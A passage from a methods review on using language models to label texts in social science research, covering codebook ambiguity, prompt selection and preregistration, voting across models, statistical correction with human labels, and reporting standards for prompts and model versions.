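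Coders can also disagree about a text because it is hard, even if it has only one right answer. Tired coders may miss a sentence in a long memo. Nakamura and colleagues examined six features of the texts, including rare words and negations, and only length clearly predicted disagreement. Lapses of attention would explain this at least as well as ambiguity.

### Clear rules that models fail to follow

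When a model breaks a clear codebook rule, the disagreement is an error by the model. Halterman and Keith tested whether models follow such a rule by adding a note to a codebook entry that the category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant. They also added a sentence in support of elephants to the document. A model that follows the codebook should drop the label only when both additions are present. Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B did poorly across the four combinations, although no human coder would have been in doubt.

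Halterman and Keith also read some of Mistral-7B's answers. In a sample of 24 reports on violence in Pakistan, they attributed 12 wrong labels to the model's misreading or poor reasoning, and one mismatch to a wrong gold label. For a manifesto sentence in favour of education funding, the model gave a label for support of the welfare state, although the codebook entry for that label explicitly excludes education. Removing the definitions from one shortened version of the codebook raised the model's F1.

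The codebook in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* depends on distinctions that can't be inferred from the category names. For example, announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, carrying it out counts as a protest, and ending it after negotiations counts as yielding. Short definitions raised the average F1 of four models from 0.46 to 0.57, and examples and rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.63. But reversing the order of the entries in the full codebook changed 21% of the labels on a sample of 312 texts. Accuracy stayed at about 62%, so a check against gold labels would not have revealed the change.

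Ambiguity can't fully explain why labels changed when the codebook was reversed, because the texts and the rules were the same in both orders. It may explain which labels changed, since a trivial edit can change a label only when two labels were almost equally likely. The study had no human coders, so it couldn't test this. A test would check whether people disagree about the texts whose labels changed, and whether human coders' labels also change when the codebook is reversed.

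These models have at most 9 billion parameters, and newer ones do better. On the reports from Pakistan, Nakamura and colleagues measured an alpha with the original labels of 0.64 for GPT-5.5 and 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, while their own coders averaged 0.46. But a model can match the original labels without following the definitions, and newer models may have seen this public dataset in training. Running the elephant test on current models would be inexpensive and more informative than these agreement scores.

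Model error and an unclear codebook can both contribute to a disagreement, since an unclear rule can leave labels nearly tied, which makes an unreliable model's labels flip. Ambiguity can't be the only cause, because Baumann and co-authors found many wrong conclusions even after leaving out texts on which annotators disagreed. With a strong current model, though, it is probably better to check the codebook first.

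### One speech under two rules

One contested text in Nakamura and colleagues' study comes from a speech by the Maldives at the United Nations. The speaker says that climate change is already happening and that environmental damage is "threatening the very survival of our people". Coders had to decide whether the passage presents climate change as a security issue.

Under the original rules, the answer is yes if the speaker describes climate change as a matter of security, conflict or instability, or as an issue for the UN Security Council. The speech exactly fits a borderline case listed in the codebook, "Existential harm or sea-level threats without security jurisdiction", but the entry doesn't specify which answer to give. One coder might answer yes, reasoning that survival is the most basic kind of security, while another might answer no because the speech doesn't mention conflict or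 the Security Council.

Under the revised codebook, the answer in such cases is yes if the speaker clearly presents climate change as a direct threat to security or existence and conveys urgency. The Maldives speech plainly describes a threat to existence. Its urgency is more debatable, because the speaker says the danger is present but doesn't call for emergency measures. In a new codebook example with the answer yes, a speaker from the Pacific warns that rising seas threaten the islands' survival, also without calling for emergency measures. The Maldives speech should therefore be a yes too.

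This makes the label more predictable, but it may not be what the original study needed. In that study, Arias defined the concept as the language of existential threat together with a suggestion that the issue belongs to the Security Council. By that definition this speech doesn't count, although most of the texts the study's topic model counted never suggested a role for the Council either. The choice matters because Arias found that small island states were less likely to present climate change as a security issue. If speeches like this one count, that finding could weaken or reverse. Coders could agree well under either rule, so their agreement wouldn't show which rule to use.

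### Sorting disagreements by cause

In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) propose an audit in which the researcher assigns a cause to each common pattern of disagreement before labeling the full collection. The researcher looks for categories with unusually low or lopsided scores, then reads five to ten of the affected texts alongside the codebook, the gold label and the model's label.

| What the researcher finds | Cause | What to do |
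| --- | --- | --- |
| The written rule clearly supports the gold label | Model error | Improve the model or the prompt |
| The rule supports the model's label, or similar texts have different gold labels | Problem with the gold labels | Record it and leave the rule alone |
| The rules are incomplete or contradictory, but the concept settles the case | Codebook defect | Clarify the rule and test it on new texts |
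| The concept itself does not settle the case | Substantive question | Ask an expert to decide |

Tai and Li tried the audit on the Pakistan codebook with Llama 3.3 70B. The definition of assassination requires a specific target, but a clarification applies the label whenever "a body is found with bullet wounds" or other signs of violence. They limited the clarification to reports indicating that the killer singled out the victim, and moved the remaining unexplained deaths to "other". They also specified when "other" applies, which the original codebook had left vague. On 1,045 new reports, F1 for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. The average across all twelve categories barely changed, so it alone would not have shown the defect or the repair.

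They left another weak category unchanged. For nearly identical reports of security forces destroying the houses or hideouts of suspected militants, the gold label was sometimes an attack on civilians and sometimes an attack on combatants, so no prompt wording could make a model match both.

The other codebook covered statements about who deserves credit for the results of European Union summits. One rule placed statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do in the descriptive category, while another allowed speakers to claim credit for future actions. The original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, while independent coders with only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The two teams may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that the original coders relied on unwritten conventions.

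A higher F1 doesn't prove that the new rule is right, so Tai and Li suggest having people apply both versions as a stronger test. Some revisions help only one model. One they based on Gemma's mistakes raised Gemma's F1 for the affected category by 0.044 but lowered Llama's average F1 by 0.035. A clearer rule should help most capable annotators, so this one may have been fitted to Gemma in particular.

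### When no rule settles the text

Some texts remain ambiguous even under a good codebook. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range of results for them, which they call ambiguity-aware bounds. Let Yᵢ be 1 if text i belongs to the category and 0 if it doesn't, and let Aᵢ be 1 if the text is ambiguous. The share of texts in the category then lies between

(1/N) Σᵢ (1 − Aᵢ)Yᵢ and (1/N) Σᵢ [(1 − Aᵢ)Yᵢ + Aᵢ]

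Counting every ambiguous text as a no gives the lower limit, and counting every one as a yes gives the upper limit. Researchers can't check a whole collection for ambiguity, so they check a random sample and use disagreement among several models to estimate how much of the rest is ambiguous. They then use the sample to correct the estimate, because models can disagree about clear texts and agree about ambiguous ones.

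Suppose the invented study has 500 posts from before the platform's rule change, of which 100 are clearly RELEVANT and 20 are ambiguous. Of the 500 posts from after the change, 110 are clearly RELEVANT and 40 are ambiguous. Depending on how the ambiguous posts are labeled, the share of RELEVANT posts is between 20% and 24% before the change and between 22% and 30% after it. The share could have fallen by as much as 2 percentage points or risen by as much as 10, so the researcher can't say whether talk about moderation grew.

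This range may be too cautious. To get a fall, the researcher would have to count the ambiguous posts as RELEVANT before the change and as NOT_RELEVANT after it. If those posts are all complaints about a single banned user, no consistent rule would do that. Talk about moderation rose by 6 points if such complaints are counted in both periods, and by 2 points if they are left out of both. When the ambiguous texts fall into a few recognisable types, reporting the result under each plausible rule is more informative than reporting the range.

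Nakamura and colleagues applied the bounds to Arias's UN speeches. Even with the revised codebook, they judged 24 of 200 passages ambiguous, and defensible choices about how to label such passages could reverse the sign of a coefficient. An ordinary regression on the models' labels gave a much more precise estimate, but only because it assumed every passage had one correct label.

### What readers need under each explanation

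If unstable labels come from an unreliable model, readers need the prompt exactly as the model received it, including the order of the entries and the names of the labels, because each may have affected the result. If they come from an unclear codebook, the exact phrasing matters less than the decision rules and the hard cases. Readers need to know which kinds of text were in dispute, how the researcher resolved the disputes and how many remained unresolved.

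If the researcher hasn't trained the model on labelled texts, the filled-in prompts contain all the project's instructions to it. A codebook for people may be less complete, because the human coders who produced the gold labels may have settled many cases in meetings. Readers of a paper that prints its whole template may therefore still be unable to understand the labels used to validate it, unless the paper also includes those decisions.

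Running several models and reading the texts they label differently is an easy way to find hard cases, but researchers should also read a random sample in case the models all make the same mistake. In the invented study, the researcher could publish the post about the suspended brother with its label, the rule behind it and the number of similar posts in each period. A reader who thinks such posts shouldn't count could then subtract them and see whether the reported growth remains.

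## Choosing, combining and correcting results from many prompts

A researcher who tests several prompts gets several sets of labels and has to decide how to use them. Some procedures prevent the researcher from reporting an inflated accuracy figure or picking the prompt with the most convenient result. Others are meant to make the labels or the final estimate more accurate. A procedure that solves one of these problems often doesn't help with the others.

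### Freezing the prompt before the test

McLaren and colleagues recommend choosing the model and prompt in a fixed order. The researcher first rules out models that are too slow or expensive, then has the rest label a few hundred human-coded texts using a plain prompt with no examples. The researcher keeps the best model and checks whether adding examples to the prompt improves its scores. If the scores are still too low, the researcher tries personas and requests for reasoning, which come last because they had the least reliable effects in the benchmark.

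This order keeps the number of trials small, but it may lead a researcher to discard a good combination early. On the climate task, DeepSeek R1 did badly without examples, so a researcher following these steps would have dropped it before seeing how much examples helped. That would have mattered little, since Qwen 3 scored higher anyway.

Each additional prompt tried also raises the risk of choosing one that happens to suit the sample. Suppose a researcher uses 100 texts to compare ten prompts that are all 80% accurate in the long run. If the prompts' errors were unrelated, the best of the ten would score about 86% by luck. Real prompts share many errors, so the gap is usually smaller, but the top score will still tend to be too high.

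The usual remedy in machine learning is to divide the human-labelled texts into three parts. The researcher takes examples from the first part, compares prompts and models on the second, and tests the final version once on the third. This is difficult for small projects, because an accuracy of 80% on 100 held-out texts has a margin of error of about eight points either way. McLaren and colleagues say that two parts are enough if the researcher gives the model the human coders' codebook unchanged. Even then, a researcher who picks the best of six models on the second part will report a score that is slightly too high.

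### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

In most research, preregistration works because the researcher writes down the hypothesis and the analysis before collecting the data. With machine labels, the texts and the model are already available, so a researcher could try fifty prompts and then preregister the one that gave the most convenient results.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers commit to running their analysis on a model that has not been released yet. The researcher chooses the prompt using current models and registers it with the settings, the parsing rules, the statistical test and a rule for which future models qualify. The researcher then runs the analysis on the first qualifying model released. In the invented study, the rule might name four model families and require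 an F1 of at least 0.70 on a fixed set of gold-labelled posts.

They tested this on two tasks with a known answer. In one, models decided whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. They assumed the true share was zero. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and chose the day with fewer calories. The second day was correct in about half the pairs. They used 11 configurations, including prompts that hinted at the desired answer. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model marked at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

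The next model released did not repeat the false result in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries, roughly 73% in both tasks. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment in March 2026. Seven configurations had produced a false result on the model released just before, and six of them did not repeat it on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released afterwards.

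The diary result is weaker evidence than it looks. Guessing on 100 pairs would reach 53% about three times in ten. A conventional one-sided test would require 59%, which only two of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration reached. 76% of the combinations stayed below 53%, so a configuration that had "worked" on one model failed on the next about as often as any other. Many of these hacks were probably chance results, so there was no reason to expect them to recur. The reviews include clearer cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 13 of the 100 reviews as AI-written when it received them in batches of ten, and the next model marked none.

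Still, the protocol stops a researcher from searching for a result on the model that produces the published labels. Waiting for a newer model without committing to a prompt would not prevent this search, because four of the six models released after the preregistration still gave a false result with at least one configuration. The median wait for a new model was about ten days, which is short for academic publishing. Thomas and colleagues concede that someone could privately preregister many prompts and publish only the one that worked, although registries have some defences against this. The protocol also doesn't make the labels more accurate, because a prompt that lacks a decision rule will still lack it when the new model arrives.

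### Showing the results of every reasonable prompt

A researcher can report results from all the defensible prompts instead of choosing one. In a specification curve analysis, the researcher lists the reasonable options for each choice, runs the analysis with many or all of the combinations, and plots the estimates from smallest to largest. A grid below the plot usually shows which options produced each estimate, so the reader can quickly see whether all the high estimates come from one model or one wording.

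Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, adapt this method to prompts, though they study simulated survey respondents rather than annotation. A model answers opinion questions as if it were a particular kind of voter, and the researchers compare its answers with real people's answers from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. They vary the model, the persona, the framing of the question, the system prompt, the temperature and the number of examples. The full grid has 2,592 combinations, and the analysis uses 600 specifications on three questions from the 2024 survey.

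To find out which choice matters most, they use eta squared:

η² = variation between the averages for each option / total variation

On gun control, the framing of the question explained about two and a half times as much of the variation as the model did (η² of 0.160 versus 0.065). On the other two questions, the model explained the most variation. The difference between Democrats and Republicans had the same direction in 95% of the specifications for two of the three questions and in 83% for the other.

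The specifications mostly agreed on the direction of the partisan difference, which would usually be read as a sign that it is robust, but they overestimated its size. On the questions that Crainic and colleagues consider well posed, the simulated gap between the parties was about 1.7 to 2.2 times as large as the gap among real respondents.

An advantage of annotation is that researchers can use gold labels to rule out poor prompts before they enter the curve. This partly answers Auspurg's objection to an earlier study of this kind, that inferior analyses obscure the valid ones. Thomas and colleagues worry instead that researchers can leave out awkward specifications. Preregistering the list of specifications would help prevent this.

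A curve also doesn't show which estimates are right. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), the study of 2,361 hypotheses, found that at least one combination of model and prompt gave the correct conclusion for 99% of the hypotheses without a true difference and 96% of those with one. At least one combination gave a wrong conclusion almost as often, so nearly every complete curve from that experiment would contain both right and wrong conclusions. Suppose the invented study has 20 estimates, of which 17 show a rise in talk about moderation and three don't. If those three come from the only prompts with decision rule 1, which excludes posts that merely carry a warning, then the three are right. Readers can discover this only if all the templates are public.

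### Voting across prompts and models

Voting combines the labels before the analysis. Each text gets the label that most prompts or models gave it. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is still right 80% of the time, and the extra labels add cost without improving accuracy.

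*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the formula for cases in between. If N voters are each right with probability p, and the average correlation between their being right is ρ, the variance of the share who are right is

(p(1 − p) / N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The variance shrinks towards zero as N grows if the voters are independent (ρ = 0), but never falls below p(1 − p)ρ if they are correlated. Dividing N by the expression in the second bracket gives the number of independent voters that would produce the same variance as the panel.

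*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies this idea to a panel of nine models. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent voters. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to fewer than three. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent.

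A vote can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was correct on 84% of the legal questions, compared with 91% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98% of the questions, but most models often chose the same wrong option. Exam-style questions like these include some wrong answers written to be tempting, so shared errors may be more common than in annotation.

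Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found many shared errors in annotation too. For each pair of models, they divided the number of texts both mislabelled by the number at least one mislabelled. On the tweets by members of Congress, this ratio averaged 0.52 for pairs of generative models, compared with about 0.13 if the errors had been unrelated. The five best configurations all mislabelled the same 298 tweets, about a tenth of the total. RoBERTa, the older classifier trained on labelled texts, labelled 182 of these correctly, but the other five would still have outvoted it.

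They therefore recommend comparing the models' errors on gold-labelled texts before deciding whether to combine their labels by voting. The researcher should use the best model if the models fail on the same texts, but can test whether voting helps if they fail on different ones. Choosing only the most accurate models does not solve the problem of shared errors, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accurate models share more errors, as do models from the same developer.

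Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also suggest that a unanimous vote provides great certainty about a label, and that close votes can go to a human coder. Sending close votes to a coder is sensible, but their claim about unanimous votes is hard to reconcile with the 298 tweets in their own study that five configurations unanimously mislabelled.

Voting across paraphrases on one model helps even less. It can reduce the variation in labels caused by wording, which is useful when a prompt has a low Prompt Stability Score, but it will usually reproduce the mistakes that the paraphrases share with the original prompt.

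### Correcting the estimate with human labels

Design-based supervised learning (DSL) leaves the errors in the labels and removes their average effect on the estimate. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, designed it for studies in which the text label is the outcome of a regression. It works as follows:

1. The language model labels every text.
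2. The researcher draws a random sample in which each text has a known chance of selection, and people label the sample.
3. A statistical model learns from the hand-labelled texts to predict the human label, using the language model's label and any other useful information. It makes a prediction for every text.
4. The researcher corrects the predictions, using the errors found in the sample.
5. The corrected values go into the regression in place of the labels.

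The correction in the fourth step is

Ỹᵢ = ĝᵢ + (Rᵢ / πᵢ)(Yᵢ − ĝᵢ)

where ĝᵢ is the prediction for text i, Yᵢ is the human label, Rᵢ is 1 if people labelled the text and 0 if they didn't, and πᵢ is the text's chance of selection. For a text outside the sample, the second term disappears and the prediction stays as it is. For a text in the sample, the formula multiplies the error by 1/πᵢ, because that text also stands in for similar ones that nobody checked. The statistical model in step 3 must not learn from the human label of the text it is predicting, so the researcher splits the texts into groups and predicts each group with a model trained on the others.

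In the invented study, prompt B lacks decision rule 1. With this prompt, the estimated share of RELEVANT posts rose from 22.0% to 27.6%, although the true share was 20% in both periods. Suppose the researcher randomly draws 100 of the 500 posts from each period and labels them by hand, so π is 0.2. To keep the arithmetic simple, let ĝ be the model's label, coded 1 for RELEVANT and 0 for NOT_RELEVANT.

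| | Before the rule change | After the rule change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share the model labels RELEVANT | 22.0% | 27.6% |
| False alarms in the sample of 100 | 4 | 10 |
| Missed posts in the sample of 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Average error in the sample | +2 points | +8 points |
| Corrected share | 20.0% | 19.6% |

For a false alarm in the sample, the corrected value is 1 + 5 × (0 − 1) = −4. For a missed post, it is 0 + 5 × (1 − 0) = 5. These values make no sense as labels for individual posts, but the average over all posts is right. After the rule change, the model marked 138 posts as RELEVANT. The ten false alarms subtract 50 and the two missed posts add 10, which leaves 98 out of 500, or 19.6%.

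The false rise of 5.6 points has become a fall of 0.4, but the margin of error has grown from about five points either way to about nine. The 200 human labels alone would have given a margin of about eleven. The machine labels therefore add some precision, though a real rise of six points would still usually go undetected.

The guarantee requires every text to have a known chance above zero of being selected for hand-labeling. Within that limit, Egami and colleagues allow researchers to sample some kinds of text more heavily. A researcher who hand-labels only the most recent posts, or only the confusing ones, can't use the correction. A random sample drawn to check accuracy can also be used for DSL, so many researchers would need few additional human labels.

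Egami and colleagues tested DSL on 18 datasets. In one on misinformation, the language model was 78% accurate, and its uncorrected estimate of the share of misinformation was off by nine percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate contained the true share less than 1% of the time. With 100 human labels, DSL removed the bias, and its interval contained the true share 96% of the time.

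A better prompt still helps, because more accurate labels make the corrected estimate more precise. In a study of bills in Congress, compared with using human labels alone, DSL reduced the typical error by 14% when the prompt had no examples and by 31% when it had five. Doubling the number of human labels would reduce the error by roughly as much as the five-example prompt did. In a dataset on toxicity where the model was only 57% accurate, DSL was barely more precise than human labels alone.

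DSL corrects the estimate towards the human coders' labels. If the coders misread the codebook, or the codebook is unclear about how to code complaints about banned users, the corrected estimate will reflect that problem.

### A test of 21 remedies

Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels. They chose the texts for human labelling at random, by the model's lowest stated confidence, or with a program that predicts where the model is wrong. They then used the human labels alone, mixed them with uncorrected machine labels, or combined the two with a statistical correction. The corrections were DSL and confidence-driven inference, a related method that takes more human labels where the model is probably wrong and adjusts the weight given to machine labels. Baumann and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing the model whenever they used machine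 labels.

Using only 100 human labels gave false positives for about 10% of the hypotheses without a true difference. Mixing human labels into the machine labels without a correction gave 30–40%, hardly better than machine labels alone. This is expected, because 100 human labels replace only 1% of the machine labels in a dataset of 10,000 texts. Confidence-driven inference reduced false positives to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and DSL also reduced them substantially.

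The corrections raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixtures. This comparison partly overstates the advantage of the mixtures, because a method that reports differences freely will miss few real ones. Using 1,000 human labels alone gave an overall risk of a wrong conclusion of about 20%, lower than any method that used a language model, including the corrections. The choice of model mattered less, as picking the one that did best on the human-labelled texts lowered the risk by about four percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

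However, the experiment favored the human labels, because the correct conclusion was defined as the one from the full set of human labels, and the sample could include up to 70% of a dataset. A researcher with human labels for 1,000 of 1,500 texts will reach much the same conclusion as one with labels for all 1,500, and so has less to gain from a model than someone with 1,000 labels for a million posts.

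Baumann and colleagues recommend human labels alone or confidence-driven inference for studies where a false discovery would be harmful. They suggest the uncorrected mixture when missing an effect would be worse, as in some replications. The second suggestion is hard to defend when about a third of true null hypotheses are rejected, because a replication with such labels could easily confirm a false finding.

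### Corrected estimates from several models

In Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's tests with newer models, corrections also prevented false findings but lost precision. For the congressional tweets, the sign of the coefficient for party depended on the source of the labels. All ten combinations of generative model and prompt gave the wrong sign, and eight of these estimates were statistically significant, so a specification curve would have shown all ten agreeing on the sign.

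DSL brought all ten estimates to within about 0.02 of the human result, even for the least accurate set of labels. These estimates must be averages over many simulated samples, because the confidence intervals were wide and a single corrected estimate would often be further from the human result.

With human labels for 10% of the tweets, the 95% interval was 0.46 wide for the worst of the ten combinations and 0.30 for the best. The same human labels alone gave an interval 0.25 wide, so adding any one model's labels made the estimate less precise in this dataset. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera explain, in a discussion of RoBERTa, that the corrected interval is narrower only if the classifier's errors vary less than the outcome. A researcher can check this on the validation sample before labelling the full collection. This condition may also explain why human labels alone did so well in Baumann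 and colleagues' test, which included many weak models.

A researcher can't know in advance which model will give the narrowest interval, so Timoneda and Vallejo Vera combine Gemma, Llama and Mistral in a "stacked" ensemble. They fit a logistic regression to human-labelled texts to set the weight of each model's label, then use it to estimate the probability that each remaining text is uncivil. DSL uses this probability as its prediction. Unlike a majority vote, the regression can give a poor model little weight, and DSL corrects for any errors that the models share.

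With human labels for 10% of the tweets, the ensemble's intervals were 23% narrower than those of the best single model. They were still about as wide as the intervals from the human labels alone, so adding three models and a correction gained little or no precision. The ensemble learned its weights from a separate half of the dataset, in which every tweet had a human label. In practice, researchers would have to use the same small sample for both the weights and the correction, though this probably makes little difference with only three weights to learn. On the other two datasets, the ensemble again beat the best single model, but by less.

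RoBERTa did better here than the generative models, which on average needed human labels for 18.8% of the texts to match the precision RoBERTa achieved with 10%. But RoBERTa had been trained on a large set of labelled texts, and many researchers use language models to avoid building one. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera conclude that researchers can't entirely avoid this if they want estimates that are both valid and precise.

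### Which remedies need a public template

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | What a reader needs to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen prompt and held-out test | Accuracy that is too high because of tuning | The template with a date, and the test labels |
| Preregistration for the next model | Searching for a convenient result | The registered template and the rule for choosing the model |
| Specification curve | Dependence on one prompt or model | Every template, and the rule for including them |
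| Majority vote | Errors that the voters don't share | Every template, and each voter's labels |
| DSL | Labelling errors that bias the estimate | The machine labels, human labels, chances of selection and human codebook |

DSL is the only one of these methods that readers can check without the prompt template. Its correction is valid however bad the prompt was, and anyone who has the human and model labels and each text's probability of being selected for human labeling can recompute it. The human codebook matters more with DSL because it defines what the corrected estimate measures.

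But DSL doesn't stop a researcher from correcting the results of twenty prompts and publishing the most convenient one. The corrected estimates would probably differ less than the uncorrected ones, since they all rely on the same human labels, but choosing among them could still make a borderline result significant. Preregistering the template along with the sampling plan would prevent this.

If the researcher in the invented study released everything except prompt B, a reader could confirm the corrected share of 19.6% but couldn't find out that a missing rule about warnings had caused the false alarms, or write a better prompt for next year's posts.

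## What papers disclose and what reporting standards ask

Readers can carry out most of these checks only if researchers publish enough material. The best evidence on what they publish comes from software engineering, where researchers use language models to write, translate and test code.

### Software engineering papers

Korn, Metzger and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, examined 286 papers that used language models for such tasks. The papers appeared at the field's three leading conferences between 2022 and mid-2025. The team also asked people who review for those conferences which details they consider essential:

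| Detail | Papers that report it in full | Reviewers who call it essential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the model | 92% | 98% |
| Exact version of the model | 16% | 82% |
| Every prompt, word for word | 58% | 69% |
| Reasons for the prompt's structure or wording | 51% | 55% |
| Prompts as a possible threat to the results | 22% | 61% |

Another 12% of the papers print some of their prompts but not all, so about 70% print at least one full prompt verbatim. In 44% of the papers, the researchers compare several versions of a prompt and report how each performed.

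The widest gap is in reporting the exact model version. Korn and colleagues suggest that some researchers don't realise a name like GPT-4 covers several versions. This is more convincing than their other explanation, that page limits lead researchers to leave out details, because a version takes up only a few characters. The 16% figure may slightly understate reporting for open-weight models, because the team counted only dated releases and similar identifiers as versions, and many open-weight models don't have them.

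The figure for prompts may be too low as well. The team looked for prompts in the papers themselves, so a prompt available only in an online package may have counted as missing. After two trial rounds, the six researchers divided the remaining papers among themselves, so most had only one reader, who may have made mistakes. The reviewers' answers are weaker evidence, because only 89 of the 612 people contacted gave usable ones, and those who care about prompts were probably more likely to reply.

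### An attempt to rerun published studies

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tried to repeat published studies as well as count what was missing from them. They started with 85 papers from two 2024 conferences, 69 of which used OpenAI's models. Of those 69, 18 seemed to come with complete materials, and the team managed to run five.

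Researchers repeated each of five studies up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study. They counted a published result as reproducible if it fell within the range that covered 95% of the reruns. No study met this standard for all its results. Two met it for most of their results, and three failed it for most or all.

The largest discrepancy was in a study of translation between programming languages. The study reported that about 80% of translations from Python worked, but the reruns gave between 46% and 55%. Angermeir and colleagues had to guess the model version, because the study named it only as GPT-4, and had to rebuild the environment for testing the translated code. A difference in either could have caused the gap.

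Another study had found that adding information about a piece of code to the prompt improved the model's summaries of it. In the reruns, the richer prompt was still slightly better than the ordinary one for Java, but worse for Python and PHP. Here too, the original researchers had not given the exact model version, and the team suspected that a newer version needed different prompting.

The pass rule is harder to meet when a model's scores vary little between reruns. A program for sorting computer logs failed on one measure because the published score was 0.881 and the reruns ranged from about 0.896 to 0.902, a difference few users would notice. A study of security flaws passed on two-thirds of its results, but the reruns of one of its prompts ranged from 50% to 82% in precision, so a wide range of published figures would have passed.

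Most of the other studies failed for mundane reasons. Of the 85 papers, 35 came without code or data, and another 15 had materials too incomplete to recover. Among the 18 that looked promising, the team recorded these problems, sometimes several in one study:

| Problem | Studies affected |
| --- | --- |
| Missing files | 6 |
| Unspecified or conflicting software versions | 6 |
| Ordinary bugs, such as file paths that exist only on the author's computer | 5 |
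| Models the provider had withdrawn | 5 |
| Incomplete instructions | 4 |
| Programs that would not run | 2 |
| No handling of errors during long runs | 2 |
| An outside service that had changed | 1 |

Missing prompts are not on this list, and 50 of the 85 papers reported their prompts or described the templates. In this sample, publishing a prompt was far from enough to make a study repeatable. The reruns cost only about $590 for all five studies. Angermeir and colleagues chose not to ask the original researchers for help that might have made a few more studies repeatable.

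These numbers probably overstate the difficulty of replicating text annotation studies. A study that labels posts needs the posts, the template, the model and a short program, while a tool that translates code also needs working installations of several programming languages. But missing files and unspecified versions can prevent replication of an annotation study just as easily.

Computing conferences award badges to papers whose materials pass a review, but the badges were not a reliable sign that others could reuse the materials. Roughly a year after the award, about half of the studies with a badge for reusable materials had missing files, code that didn't work or too little documentation.

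### Social science and human coders

No equivalent audit of social science annotation papers seems to exist. The nearest is *Depth and Autonomy* (Sanaei and Rajabzadeh, 2025), which collected 56 journal articles in which social scientists used language models as research tools. It recorded whether each article identified the model, gave its settings and shared the prompts, but combined these answers with others into a single score for reproducibility and rigour. The scores show that practice varies widely, but not how many articles print their prompts.

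Sanaei and Rajabzadeh also had trouble getting language models to do the coding. They ran an open-weight model five times on each article, giving it their codebook. On some questions, all five runs gave the same wrong answer, such as labeling a plain classification task as information extraction. GPT-5 did better but still confused some categories.

Desai and colleagues reviewed 27 papers in leading journals and found that only four explained how the researchers extracted labels from the model's output. Someone could reread those papers in a few days and count how many print the full prompt, the exact model version and the settings. Until then, the software engineering figures are only a rough guide to social science, where journal articles have more space but fewer researchers are used to sharing code.

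Papers were already reporting annotation poorly before researchers used language models for it. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined how 1,603 natural language processing papers from 2018 to 2025 described 2,667 human annotation tasks. The papers often report how researchers recruited annotators, the annotators' expertise and how many items they labelled. They often omit the annotators' training, language skills and pay, how researchers settled disagreements, and how far the annotators agreed. Reporting improved over the period but remained uneven.

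Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted these details from the papers. On a sample of 72 tasks, it agreed with the researchers' final answers about as well as two people agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 and 0.59, respectively). Because this agreement is modest, the broad pattern is more trustworthy than any single percentage. The modest agreement also suggests that many descriptions are too vague for careful readers to agree on what they disclose.

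Critics can reasonably demand complete prompts, even though many researchers have disclosed less about their human coders. A prompt is much easier to publish than the training and discussions that shape a coder's decisions.

### What the standards require

Several groups have written rules to close these gaps. The most relevant to social scientists is GUIDE-LLM, a 14-item checklist published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2026. For *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026) put 29 candidate items to experts in two rounds. In the second round, 80 experts voted, and an item needed more than two-thirds of the votes to stay.

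Korn and colleagues based their software engineering guideline on the reviewers' answers, and divided it into things authors must, should or may do. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera wrote their disclosure table for political and social scientists. The three differ most on how a researcher arrived at the prompt:

| Item | Feuerriegel and colleagues | Korn and colleagues | Timoneda and Vallejo Vera |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
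| Exact model version | Yes | Must | Yes |
| Date of access | Yes | No item | Yes |
| Temperature and other settings | Yes | No item | Yes |
| Exact prompt | Yes | Must | Yes, the final one |
| Reasons for the prompt's design | Optional | Must | How the researcher arrived at it |
| Other prompts tried | No item | Should | A summary |
| Processing of the model's output | Yes | No item | In the shared code |
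| Raw outputs | Optional, for conversations | No item | Whether they are available |
| Check against human judgement | Yes | No item | Yes, with the data |
| Codebook for human coders | No item | No item | Yes |

A researcher could complete all 14 required items of GUIDE-LLM without disclosing how many prompts they tried before the published one. Explaining the prompt's design was a candidate item, but too few experts voted to require it, so it is now on a separate optional list. A completed checklist would show which prompt produced the labels but give little protection against researchers trying prompts until one gives the result they want.

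Korn and colleagues' guideline has no item on settings, probably because they built it from the survey questions, none of which covered settings. Five reviewers raised the subject without being asked.

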